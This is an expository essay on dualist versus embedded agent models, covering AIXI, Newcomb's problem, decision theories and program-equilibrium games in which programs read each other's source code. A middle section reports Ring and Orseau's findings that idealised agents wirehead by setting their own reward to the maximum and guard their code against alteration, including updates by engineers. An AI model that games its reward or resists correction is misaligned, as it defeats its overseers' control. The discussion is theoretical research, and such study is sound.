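# Dualism in Agent Design: Can an Agent That Does Not Count Its Own Code Among Its Outputs Have a Coherent Self-Model?

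## Actions, policies, programs and the dualist picture of an agent

Most formal models in decision theory and the theory of artificial agents let an agent affect the world only by sending actions through a single channel. The agent's program lies outside the world that those actions affect. Researchers call this separation dualism, after the view in the philosophy of mind that mind and body are distinct substances.

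A game between two computer programs brings out what the separation omits. The programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, and each returns a single move, C (cooperate) or D (defect). The payoffs are those of Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, with the first program's payoff written first:

| | Second program plays C | Second program plays D |
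|---|---|---|
| First program plays C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First program plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the first program works through the table one column at a time. Defection earns 3 instead of 2 against C and 1 instead of 0 against D, so the program returns D. But the second program received the first one's source code before either moved, and it cooperates only if it can prove from that code that the first program will cooperate. It finds no proof and defects, so each earns 1. If the first program had been the single instruction "return C", the second would have found a short proof and cooperated, and each would have earned 2.

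The first program calculates correctly that defection earns one unit more if the opponent's move is held fixed. But the opponent's move was a response to the program's code, and the program compared only moves. Critch notes that the timing in such games is odd, because a cooperating program benefits from having its code read before it outputs its decision. One may reply that nobody can change the program's text once it is running, so the lower payoff results from how the programmer wrote it and not from a mistaken choice. Whether that reply succeeds depends on what an agent should count among its outputs. A related question is whether an agent that does not count its own program among its outputs can still have a coherent self-model, meaning a consistent set of beliefs about its own program, policy and future actions.

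### What an agent does and how it computes it

The usual formal setting comes from Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). An agent and an environment take turns in numbered cycles. In each cycle the agent sends an action, which is a single symbol, and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a function that assigns an action to every possible history. If the policy is deterministic, the percepts alone suffice as the history, because the past actions can be worked out from the policy and the percepts.

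A program, or source code, is a text that computes a policy when a machine runs it. Many programs compute the same policy. Here are two for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where `payoff(x, y)` stands for what a player earns by playing x against y:

```
def Constant(history):
    return D

def Compare(history):
    if payoff(D, C) > payoff(C, C) and payoff(D, D) > payoff(C, D):
        return D
    else:
        return C
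```

With the payoffs above, the test in `Compare` checks whether 3 exceeds 2 and 1 exceeds 0. It always succeeds, so both programs return D on every history. They are different programs that implement the same policy, so an observer who sees only their moves can never tell them apart, but someone who reads the source code easily can.

Many different programs can implement the same policy. If an agent acts for two cycles, with two possible actions and two possible percepts, it can face three histories, the empty one at the start and one for each possible first percept. A policy picks one of two actions for each history, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. The number of programs is unlimited, because anyone can lengthen a program with a comment that the machine skips. Such a comment can still change how another program responds. Critch describes a program that cooperates only with an exact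 copy of itself, so it defects against a copy with an added comment.

Hutter applies the word "policy" to the Turing machine that computes the agent's actions, that is, to the program. This is harmless in his setting, where agent and environment are two machines joined by two tapes, one carrying actions and the other percepts. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access, so the environment cannot respond to a difference between `Constant` and `Compare`. Once another agent can read the code, "policy" and "program" must be distinguished.

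An agent's output channel consists of the variables that, according to its theory, the agent sets. In Hutter's picture, this channel is the tape that carries the actions. It does not include the work tape or anything the agent computes there.

### AIXI

The best-known agent of this type is AIXI, an ideal learning agent that Hutter developed from 2000 onwards. AIXI initially knows only that some computer program generates its environment, and it chooses actions to maximise expected total reward. No computer can run it, but it is useful as a limiting case. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI as the upper bound of the Legg–Hutter score, which defines intelligence as expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones.

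Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the choice rule in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a_k$ is the action in the current cycle $k$, $o_k$ and $r_k$ are the observation and reward that follow it, and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life. Each $q$ is a program that might be generating the environment, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and $U$ is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

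The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every environment program that would turn the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$ into the percepts $o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m$, and weights each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so one extra bit of length halves the weight. Programs that contradict what the agent has already seen drop out, and AIXI learns only through this elimination. The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present cycle to the last. To its left, sums and maxima alternate in order of time. Each sum averages over the percepts that may come, and each maximum picks the best action for its cycle. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best present action rather than its value.

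Suppose AIXI is in its last cycle and only two environment programs still fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 11. The shorter program gives a reward of 1 for action *a* and 0 for *b*, while the longer gives 0 for *a* and 1 for *b*. Action *a* then scores $2^{-10}$ and *b* scores half as much, so AIXI takes *a*. If the longer program gave 3 for *b*, AIXI would take *b*.

The expression $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$ does not include the agent's own program. The environment program receives only the actions as input. It can make an opponent's move depend on $a_k$, provided that the agent sees the move only after acting, but not on which program computed $a_k$. Every environment that AIXI considers would therefore treat `Constant` and `Compare` the same way. Taking the maxima over later actions also assumes that the same maximising agent will still be there to choose in every remaining cycle,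 whatever the environment does in the meantime.

AIXI also cannot be among its own hypotheses, because each $q$ is a computable environment and AIXI is not computable. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) connects this gap to the way AIXI treats its own behaviour. AIXI predicts percepts from a probability distribution but does not draw its actions from that distribution, and its level of incomputability is higher than that of any environment in its class. In 2012, Hutter suggested that self-awareness in a technical sense might require only that an agent have and use a model of itself that covers aspects of its own algorithm. He asked whether AIXI meets that condition and left the question open.

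### Dualistic and embedded agents

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head. He doesn't need to think about his own brain, because nothing in the game can reach it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. Her body and her reasoning are made of the same material as everything else there, and her world is too large for her to model fully.

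AIXI and Alexei are "dualistic" agents in Demski and Garrabrant's terms because they stand outside their environment and interact with it only in set ways. A dualist agent reasons with a theory in which it is outside the environment and affects it only through its output channel. An embedded agent's theory includes the agent and its program as part of the world. The distinction depends on the agent's theory, not its physical location, so a robot running an approximation of AIXI would still be a dualist agent even though, like every agent anyone builds, it is physically in the world.

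Choice is harder to define for Emmy than for Alexei. Alexei can compare the results of different inputs because the game defines a result for each. Emmy takes only one action, and which one she takes is a fact about her world, so it is unclear what she is comparing when she considers the others. Her output channel is also less clearly defined. Because her world is larger than she is, it may contain a second copy of her, and Demski and Garrabrant ask whether she should then regard her decision as controlling one body or both. They still think AIXI gives a real understanding of how an agent like Alexei works, and nobody yet has a comparable theory for Emmy.

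### Three decision theories and Newcomb's problem

Theories of rational choice differ over what an agent should treat as variable when it compares its options. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the action with the best causal consequences. It holds fixed everything that the action does not cause, including whatever an opponent has already concluded from the agent's code.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the action that would be the best news to learn it had taken. It computes expected utility conditional on each action, so it gives weight to everything the action is evidence for, whether or not the action causes it.

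Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the policy that would be best if its program computed it, judging from its standpoint before any observation. Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where the agent chose only one output for the input it had received. A 2010 revision changed this to choosing a whole policy.

An agent using CDT or EDT chooses among actions, and one using UDT chooses among policies. Under none of the three does the agent choose the text of its own program.

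The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor with an excellent record has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. Yet nearly all agents who take only the opaque box leave with $1,000,000, while nearly all who take both leave with $1,000. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is right.

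If the agent is a program, the predictor can work out its choice by reading its source code or running a copy. Newcomb's problem then has the same structure as the opening game, in which another party inspects the program before it acts.

### Who raised the issue

Some of the difficulty was visible from the start. In 2003 Hutter discussed robots that must keep their own batteries charged. Such a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, with too little time to learn from what happened. He proposed building in some basic survival behaviour and left the formal model unchanged.

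Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring changed the model in two papers from 2011 and two from 2012. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) took agents patterned on AIXI and made their code part of the environment, which could read and overwrite it. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) described the traditional framework as "reminiscent of dualism" and warned that an agent which fails to recognise that something might alter its computing device or memory may behave very riskily. They observed that AIXI cannot, even in principle, predict a change to its own source code, such as an update by its human engineers. They then defined agents that the environment itself computes. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard credited their work and wrote of a "Cartesian dualist perspective".

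Other writers took up the question on LessWrong, the discussion site where Dai had published his theory. By April 2013 Vanessa Kosoy had listed a "Duality (Anvil) problem" among the defects of the Legg–Hutter measure. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* explains that, under this measure, the agent is not part of the physical universe it tries to model, and nothing that happens in that universe can modify it. It also proposes Kosoy's own measures, which rate programs.

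Rob Bensinger called the same separation "Cartesianism" in a series of posts that ran into 2014. The series also discussed bridge hypotheses, which an agent might use to connect its experience to a physical world. In *The Problem with AIXI* he argued that AIXI's method of prediction fails as a foundation for artificial intelligence because it is Cartesian, not because it is uncomputable. Hutter had already described AIXI*tl*, a computable version that limits running time and program length, but Bensinger argued that it has the same problem. A machine running AIXI*tl* would be a physical object, so its surroundings could influence it in ways it could not perceive, and it would affect them and itself in ways it never chose as actions.

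## Three ways the world can depend on an agent's program

Whether an agent loses anything by not counting its program among its outputs depends on what the rest of the world responds to. A vending machine responds to the buttons a robot presses. A negotiator who has read the robot's code to learn which offers it would accept is responding to choices the robot may never have to make. An operating system that shuts down any process using too much memory responds to the program itself, even if a program that used less memory would have made all the same choices.

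Under action-dependence, each percept depends only on earlier percepts and the actions the agent has taken. Under policy-dependence, a percept may also depend on what the agent will do later or would do in other histories, as when a predictor reads the agent's code only to work out its choice. Under program-dependence, a percept may depend on the program's text, running time, memory use or physical condition.

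### When the environment responds only to actions

Suppose an agent lives for $m$ cycles. Let $\mu(e_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$ be the probability that the environment returns the percept $e_t$ after the history $h_{t-1}$ and the action $a_t$. Under action-dependence, $\mu$ takes no other input. Let $p$ and $p'$ be two programs that compute the same deterministic policy $\pi$. When $p$ runs, the probability of a complete history $h_m$ is

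$$P_p(h_m) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \,[a_t = \pi(h_{t-1})]\;\mu(e_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$$

where the square bracket equals 1 if the action is the one that the policy gives for that history, and 0 otherwise. The program $p$ appears on the left but nowhere on the right, so replacing $p$ with $p'$ leaves every probability unchanged. The expected payoff is the total reward in each history weighted by the probability of that history. It follows that $p$ and $p'$ have the same expected payoff. If the policy randomises, the probability of the action takes the place of the bracket and the proof still works.

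Each policy therefore has a single value, $V(\pi)$. No program can do better than the highest $V(\pi)$, and every program that computes the best policy reaches it, so leaving the code out of the output channel loses no value in this case. The agent can also safely compare actions one at a time, working back from the last cycle as AIXI does, because changing the action after a given history affects only what follows it.

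The proof relies on two conditions. First, the payoff must be a function of the history. This fails if the payoff includes the owner's electricity bill, because `Constant` is cheaper to run than `Compare` even though the environment treats them alike. Second, the environment must wait for the agent's action. Hutter's model meets this condition because a cycle advances only when the agent has written its action, however long the calculation takes.

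### When two programs with one policy earn different amounts

`Constant` and `Compare` both defect on every history. Suppose each of them plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that counts lines:

```
def LineCounter(source):
    if number_of_lines(source) <= 3:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

`Constant` has two lines, so `LineCounter` cooperates and `Constant` earns 3. `Compare` has five lines, so `LineCounter` defects and `Compare` earns 1. Both programs always return D, so the difference in payoff comes from their length. The policy "always return D" therefore has no single value against this opponent. Assigning it the average, 2, requires guessing that the two programs are equally likely to be running, and neither program ever earns 2.

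### Newcomb's problem

In the version of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, analyse, the predictor is right 99% of the time. It may read every line of the agent's code, but it uses the code only to work out which boxes the agent will take. Two programs that both take only the opaque box therefore fare equally well. In terms of the formula above, $\mu$ gains $\pi$ as a further input, $p$ still does not appear, and each policy still has a value:

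$$V(\text{one box}) = 0.99 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$990{,}000$$

$$V(\text{both boxes}) = 0.99 \times \$1{,}000 + 0.01 \times \$1{,}001{,}000 = \$11{,}000$$

Comparing single actions while holding everything earlier fixed fails here. A different action means a different policy, and the predictor responds to the policy before the agent acts.

An agent using CDT makes that comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares represent it with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Arrows run from the agent's predisposition to both its act and the prediction, and from the prediction to the opaque box. The act and the content of the box together determine the outcome.

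To evaluate taking one box, the agent sets the act to "one box", deletes the arrow that leads into the act, and recomputes only what lies downstream of it. This procedure is the do-operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The opaque box does not lie downstream of the act, so the probability that it is full keeps its old value, $q$. The agent then repeats the procedure for taking both boxes:

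$$\text{one box: } \$1{,}000{,}000\,q$$

$$\text{both boxes: } \$1{,}001{,}000\,q + \$1{,}000\,(1-q) = \$1{,}000{,}000\,q + \$1{,}000$$

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more for every value of $q$, so the agent takes both. The predictor can follow the same reasoning, so it usually leaves the opaque box empty, and such agents average $11,000.

In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky had earlier traced the deleted arrow back to the source code. The agent's act depends on its present code, which correlates with the code the predictor examined to decide whether to fill the box. Once the agent cuts the arrow between code and act, its calculation no longer connects its act to the contents of the box.

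The same structure is visible when the whole problem is a program, as in *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, a LessWrong post. In slightly adapted form:

```
def winnings():
    opaque = 1000000 if predictor() == "one box" else 0
    if agent() == "one box":
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

An agent using CDT tries out different values for `agent()` and gives `predictor()` a fixed probability distribution, as it does for every computation, other than its own, that it cannot simulate. The calculation goes wrong because `predictor()` computes what `agent()` returns.

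This connection remains even when an agent fully knows its own code. Yudkowsky imagines two calculators, both set on Earth to compute 123 × 456 and then sent to Mars and Venus. Someone who has inspected both machines but has not done the multiplication can be confident that the displays will match without knowing what they will show. When the calculator on Venus shows 56,088, she learns what the one on Mars shows. Neither display causes the other, and their common origin cannot explain the remaining correlation because she already knows the exact state in which both machines left the factory. Yudkowsky concludes that the graph needs an additional node for the result of the multiplication. An agent that has read its own code but not yet reached a decision is in the same position with respect to the predictor.

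Yudkowsky and Soares build this node into functional decision theory (FDT). An agent using FDT regards its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and compares what would happen under different outputs. The act and the prediction both depend on that output, so they change together, and the agent compares $990,000 with $11,000. An agent using UDT compares the same two figures, since they are the values of the two policies. An agent using EDT also arrives at them, because the opaque box is 99% likely to be full given that the agent takes it alone. But if the EDT agent is already certain that it will take both boxes, it cannot compute a probability conditional on taking only one.

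If the predictor is right with probability $s$ whichever choice the agent makes, agents that take one box earn more on average than agents that take both whenever $s$ exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance.

EDT gives worse advice when an action is evidence of something that does not depend on the agent at all. In the smoking lesion problem, a hypothetical lesion makes people fond of smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An agent using EDT abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though abstaining does not reduce its risk of cancer. Agents using CDT or FDT smoke. An agent using one version of EDT also smokes, reasoning that it can already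 feel its craving and learns nothing more from acting on it, but this agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares separate Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion problem by asking which binding commitments a CDT agent would accept in advance. Before the predictor examines it, the agent would commit to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the opaque box. It would refuse a commitment not to smoke, because that would not lower its risk of cancer. The lesion, unlike the prediction, does not depend on the agent's policy.

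FDT requires a graph that specifies how the output of the agent's decision function affects everything else, and nobody has a general method for constructing one. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Many philosophers also reject FDT's verdict on Newcomb's problem. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment takes Newcomb cases to support CDT, and cases from the philosopher Arif Ahmed to support EDT. On Kment's account, an agent should use EDT when it evaluates an option while assuming that its action is determined by facts its decision does not causally affect. The text of a deterministic program, together with its input, looks like such a fact, so an agent that knows it is a deterministic program may have reason to use EDT on this account.

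### Decision-determined problems and the charge of unfairness

Defenders of CDT usually reply to the figures above that the predictor is rewarding irrational agents. Anyone can design a problem that favours a bad theory. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a rule of choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Agents that follow it do very well if a predictor pays only them and punishes all others, but nobody would adopt the rule for that reason.

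Yudkowsky answered in 2010 by defining a class of problems he called decision-determined, in which the payoffs depend on nothing about the agent except what it decides. Newcomb's problem qualifies because what the predictor puts in the box and which boxes the agent takes both depend on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. The alphabet problem does not qualify, because its predictor pays for a method of choosing. In a narrower class, the action-determined problems, the payoffs depend on the agent only through actions it has already performed, and an agent using CDT does as well as any other.

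Nozick's original version falls outside the decision-determined class on a technicality. In his version, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to decide by something like a coin toss. An agent that takes one box because of a coin toss therefore gets nothing, while an agent that takes one box after deliberation gets the million.

Policy-dependence can arise without a predictor as strange as Newcomb's. In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift in return for $1,000 payable in the city. The driver cannot enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, agents using CDT or EDT see nothing to gain by paying, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind. Suppose that death costs $1,000,000 and that the driver misjudges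 1% of the agents who would pay and 1% of those who would not. The policy of paying then costs $10,990 on average, and the policy of refusing costs $990,000. The driver responds to what the agent would do in the city, so that part of the agent's policy matters even if the agent never gets there.

Program-dependence is harder to defend against the charge of unfairness. In the comments on Kosoy's post *Identity and quining in UDT*, KnaveOfAllTrades describes a world where a proton beam destroys any physical copy of a certain algorithm as soon as it starts to run. The beam could target any algorithm, and the targeted algorithm fails before it has decided anything, so we can't judge from its failure how well it decides. Kosoy accepts that no decision theory is best for every problem and replies that this problem is not decision-determined. CDT is optimal for action-determined problems, and UDT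 is meant to be optimal for the wider class of decision-determined problems.

Limiting the class in this way does not remove every rigged case. Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in it. They report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which an FDT agent with accurate beliefs does worse than a rival. They then describe a game that exposes a gap in the definition. Someone keeps a copy of Fiona, their name for an agent using FDT, and punishes every player who acts as the copy does. The copy's action is a constant, so the penalty depends only on the player's action. Yet Fiona loses every time, while agents using other theories may win. The anti-Newcomb problem raises a similar difficulty. Kosoy proposes private randomness as a remedy for a game of this type. If the copied agent picks uniformly among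 $n$ options, every player matches the copy with probability $1/n$ and no theory is at a disadvantage.

These disputes are about which problems can serve as tests of a decision theory. A designer has to choose which program to run, so program-dependence matters to them even if it is unfair. It also arises without anyone intending to punish a particular text. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* describes a predictor with much less computing power than the agent. The predictor expects the agent to take both boxes unless it can prove that the agent will take only one. Suppose one program is the single instruction "take the opaque box", and another takes the same box after a long calculation that the predictor cannot follow. The short program earns $1,000,000 and the long one earns nothing. The predictor was trying to forecast the choice, but what it could prove depended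 on the program's text. As a remedy, the post suggests an agent that tries short proofs before long ones, so that it can establish early that its own output and the prediction must agree.

Program-dependence also arises when a program recognises its partners by comparing source code, as CliqueBot does. It can arise through memory too, because an agent's stored history sits in physical hardware that the environment may be able to alter. Orseau and Ring (2012) study this possibility in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* and find that in certain environments only an agent whose behaviour is truly random can be optimal. Their measure of space-time embedded intelligence, proposed the same year, takes running time and storage into account. In all these cases a different program could have done better, so the agent is less helpless than the victim of the proton beam.

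### Agents whose code the environment can rewrite

Damage to the program is the most drastic form of program-dependence, and Ring and Orseau examined it in 2011 in two stages. They first gave their agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it, and only then exposed the agents' code to the environment. They compared four types of agent that differ in what gives them utility and how they weight the future:

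| Agent | What gives it utility | With a delusion box | With its code also at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal | Sets its own reward to the maximum | Acts like an agent that only preserves its code |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal | Supplies itself with those observations | May seek a safe place to use the box, or pursue the goal outside it |
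| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its inputs | Makes its inputs predictable | Protects its code, at the risk of blinding itself |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Does not use the box consistently | Protects its code so that it can go on learning |

The reinforcement-learning agent starts using the box at the latest when the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is its average reward without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.

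The goal-seeking agent prefers to reach its goal sooner, and each extra step halves the value of success. If the box can produce the required observations in three steps and honest work takes five, the agent will choose the box when its chance of success is above one quarter. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to feed itself a sequence so regular that it makes no prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box, because observations it has written itself rule out few hypotheses about the world outside.

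All of this can happen under action-dependence, because the agent's instructions to the delusion box are part of its action. A dualist agent can therefore deceive itself through its ordinary output channel. In the second stage, each action also includes a proposal for the agent's next program, and each observation includes the program that will actually run next. Ring and Orseau replace AIXI's maximum over later actions with the action the new program would select, so an agent that foresees damage to its code also foresees the bad choices that would follow.

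They add a fifth agent, the survival agent, which receives utility 1 whenever its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. This agent may stop exploring. Suppose that each time the agent takes action 0, the environment deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it would not find out if the environment later became harmless.

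Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent in a special case where only two programs are possible. These are the original program and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to output 0. As long as the original program runs, it can use the box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step. If the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0. The agent can therefore get full reward for exactly as long as it keeps its original code, so both agents maximise the same quantity. The knowledge-seeking agent does not reduce to a survival agent in this way. It needs working code to learn, but it can keep that code and still encounter nothing new.

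Ring and Orseau present these claims as "statements" with "arguments" because not all of them have rigorous proofs. The match with the survival agent holds for agents that already know their environment, and Ring and Orseau only expect learning agents to approach it. Their model is also still partly dualist, because an infinitely fast device outside the environment runs the code. The environment can rewrite the program but cannot slow down the computation.

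Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, later studied changes that an agent makes to itself. They conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent's value function accounts for the consequences of such changes and evaluates the future with the agent's current utility function. Protecting the code is not enough by itself, because the reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can set its own reward to 1 at every step while its program remains intact for its whole life.

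## Games in which programs read each other's source code

Much of what researchers know about opponents that respond to source code comes from program games. A program game starts from an ordinary game, called the base game, in which player $i$ chooses an action $a_i$ and receives the payoff $u_i(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$. In the program game, each player submits a program instead. Every program receives the other programs' source code as input and returns an action, and the players then collect the payoffs that the base game attaches to those actions. If $p_i$ is player $i$'s program and $p_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's, player $i$ can expect

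$$U_i(p_1, \ldots, p_n) = \mathbb{E}\,[u_i(a_1, \ldots, a_n)], \quad \text{where } a_j = p_j(p_{-j}) \text{ for every } j$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ allows for programs that randomise. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. It is a list of programs in which no player can gain by replacing only their own, so $U_i(p_i, p_{-i}) \ge U_i(p'_i, p_{-i})$ for every player $i$ and every alternative program $p'_i$.

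Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), traced the idea to John von Neumann, who explained in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In a program game, the instructions determine the player's action, and the file is also a move because the other player's program reads it and responds.

As in the opening game, the usual argument for defection fails because the opponent's action can depend on the code it reads. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* points out that each Nash equilibrium of the base game has a program equilibrium that reproduces it, but other program equilibria lead to actions that would not be an equilibrium if the players chose them directly.

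### Cooperating only with exact copies

R. Preston McAfee, in *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions* (1984), and Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, each found a program that cooperates with itself in a single round. Ken Binmore also considered players in the 1980s that were Turing machines and exchanged their code numbers before the game, although he regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. Tennenholtz later arrived at the same program as McAfee and Howard. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot:

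```
def CliqueBot(source):
    if source == my_source:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Here `my_source` is the program's own text, which a program can reconstruct even if nobody supplies it. With the payoffs used so far, two players who both submit CliqueBot earn 2 each. If one submits any other text, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so both submitting CliqueBot is a program equilibrium.

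Tennenholtz extended the method to every finite game. His theorem says which payoffs a program equilibrium can produce. The players must be able to reach them by choosing their actions independently, at random if they like, and each player must receive at least their threat point:

$$v_i = \min_{s_{-i}} \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, s_{-i})$$

This is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold player $i$ by choosing their strategies $s_{-i}$, when player $i$ responds as well as possible. The achievable payoffs are exactly those that meet the two conditions.

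To prove it, Tennenholtz wrote one program for every player to submit. The program lists each player's part in the desired outcome and the strategies the others can use to hold that player to the threat point. It then compares the submitted texts. If they all match, it plays its owner's part. If one player's text differs, every other program punishes that player. Results of this kind are known as folk theorems, and the familiar ones concern repeated games, where players can punish a deviation in later rounds. By comparing texts, players can make the same threat in a single round.

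In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player's threat point is 1, since a player who defects gets at least 1 and an opponent who defects can keep them from getting more. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection therefore both qualify, and so do some unequal outcomes. For example, if the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates three times in four, they earn 1.5 and 2.25 on average, and some program equilibrium produces exactly those payoffs. The theorem shows which outcomes can be stable, but not which one the players will reach.

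CliqueBot is also fragile. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gives the example of a player who writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". This program follows the same rule as CliqueBot but is worded differently, so the two defect against each other. To cooperate, two players who write their programs separately would need to agree on every character in advance.

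A longer list of acceptable texts helps only a little, because someone still has to write it in advance. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, generalised Howard's program to recognise a class of related programs as kin, but programs in one class still fail to recognise those in another.

### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues looked for a program that could work out for itself whether an opponent was worth cooperating with. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it:

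```
def FairBot(source):
    if PA proves "the opponent returns C against FairBot":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms about the natural numbers that can also express statements about programs. The program that read its opponent's code in the opening game was a FairBot. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable.

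It is harder to see what happens when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, settles the matter. Write $\Box P$ for the statement that PA has a proof of $P$. The theorem states:

$$\text{If PA proves } \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then PA proves } P.$$

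By Löb's theorem, PA can prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$ only for statements $P$ that it can already prove. This may be surprising, since the formula means only that if PA can prove $P$, then $P$ is true.

The proof of the theorem constructs a self-referential sentence $\Psi$ that is equivalent to "if PA proves $\Psi$, then $P$". Suppose that PA proves $\Psi$. Then PA also proves that it proves $\Psi$, and from these two facts it can derive $P$. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves $\Box\Psi \rightarrow \Box P$. By assumption PA also proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$, so it proves $\Box\Psi \rightarrow P$, which is equivalent to $\Psi$. PA therefore proves $\Psi$ and, by the earlier reasoning, $P$.

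For two FairBots, let $A$ be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and $B$ the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Vladimir Slepnev first showed that they cooperate, in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues give the argument in this form:

1. From the two programs' code, PA proves $\Box B \rightarrow A$ and $\Box A \rightarrow B$.
2. It follows that if PA proves both $A$ and $B$, then both are true: $(\Box A \wedge \Box B) \rightarrow (A \wedge B)$.
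3. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" contains a proof of each, so $\Box(A \wedge B) \rightarrow (\Box A \wedge \Box B)$.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give $\Box(A \wedge B) \rightarrow (A \wedge B)$.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $A \wedge B$.

Each FairBot's search therefore succeeds, and both cooperate. This is an equilibrium because no program can defect against FairBot and still get it to cooperate, so no opponent can earn more than 2.

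The argument depends only on how the two programs use proofs, so their source code can differ. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do some that search for proofs in different formal systems. A FairBot cooperates even when one of the two systems contains an axiom that contradicts the other.

No real program can carry out FairBot's test as written, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether PA proves it. A practical version searches only for proofs of up to $k$ characters. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for such bounded searches, and two bounded FairBots cooperate once $k$ is large enough. If $k$ is too small, such as ten, they find no proof and defect.

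The limit also makes FairBot respond to the opponent's program as well as its policy, like the predictor with little computing power in the previous section. FairBot defects against an opponent that cooperates if no proof of the opponent's cooperation fits within $k$ characters.

### A cautious rule that cooperates and a generous one that defects

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compare the limited FairBot, which they call DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), with CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most $k$ characters that the opponent will defect. CUPOD seems more generous because it never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it, whereas DUPOC guarantees only that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

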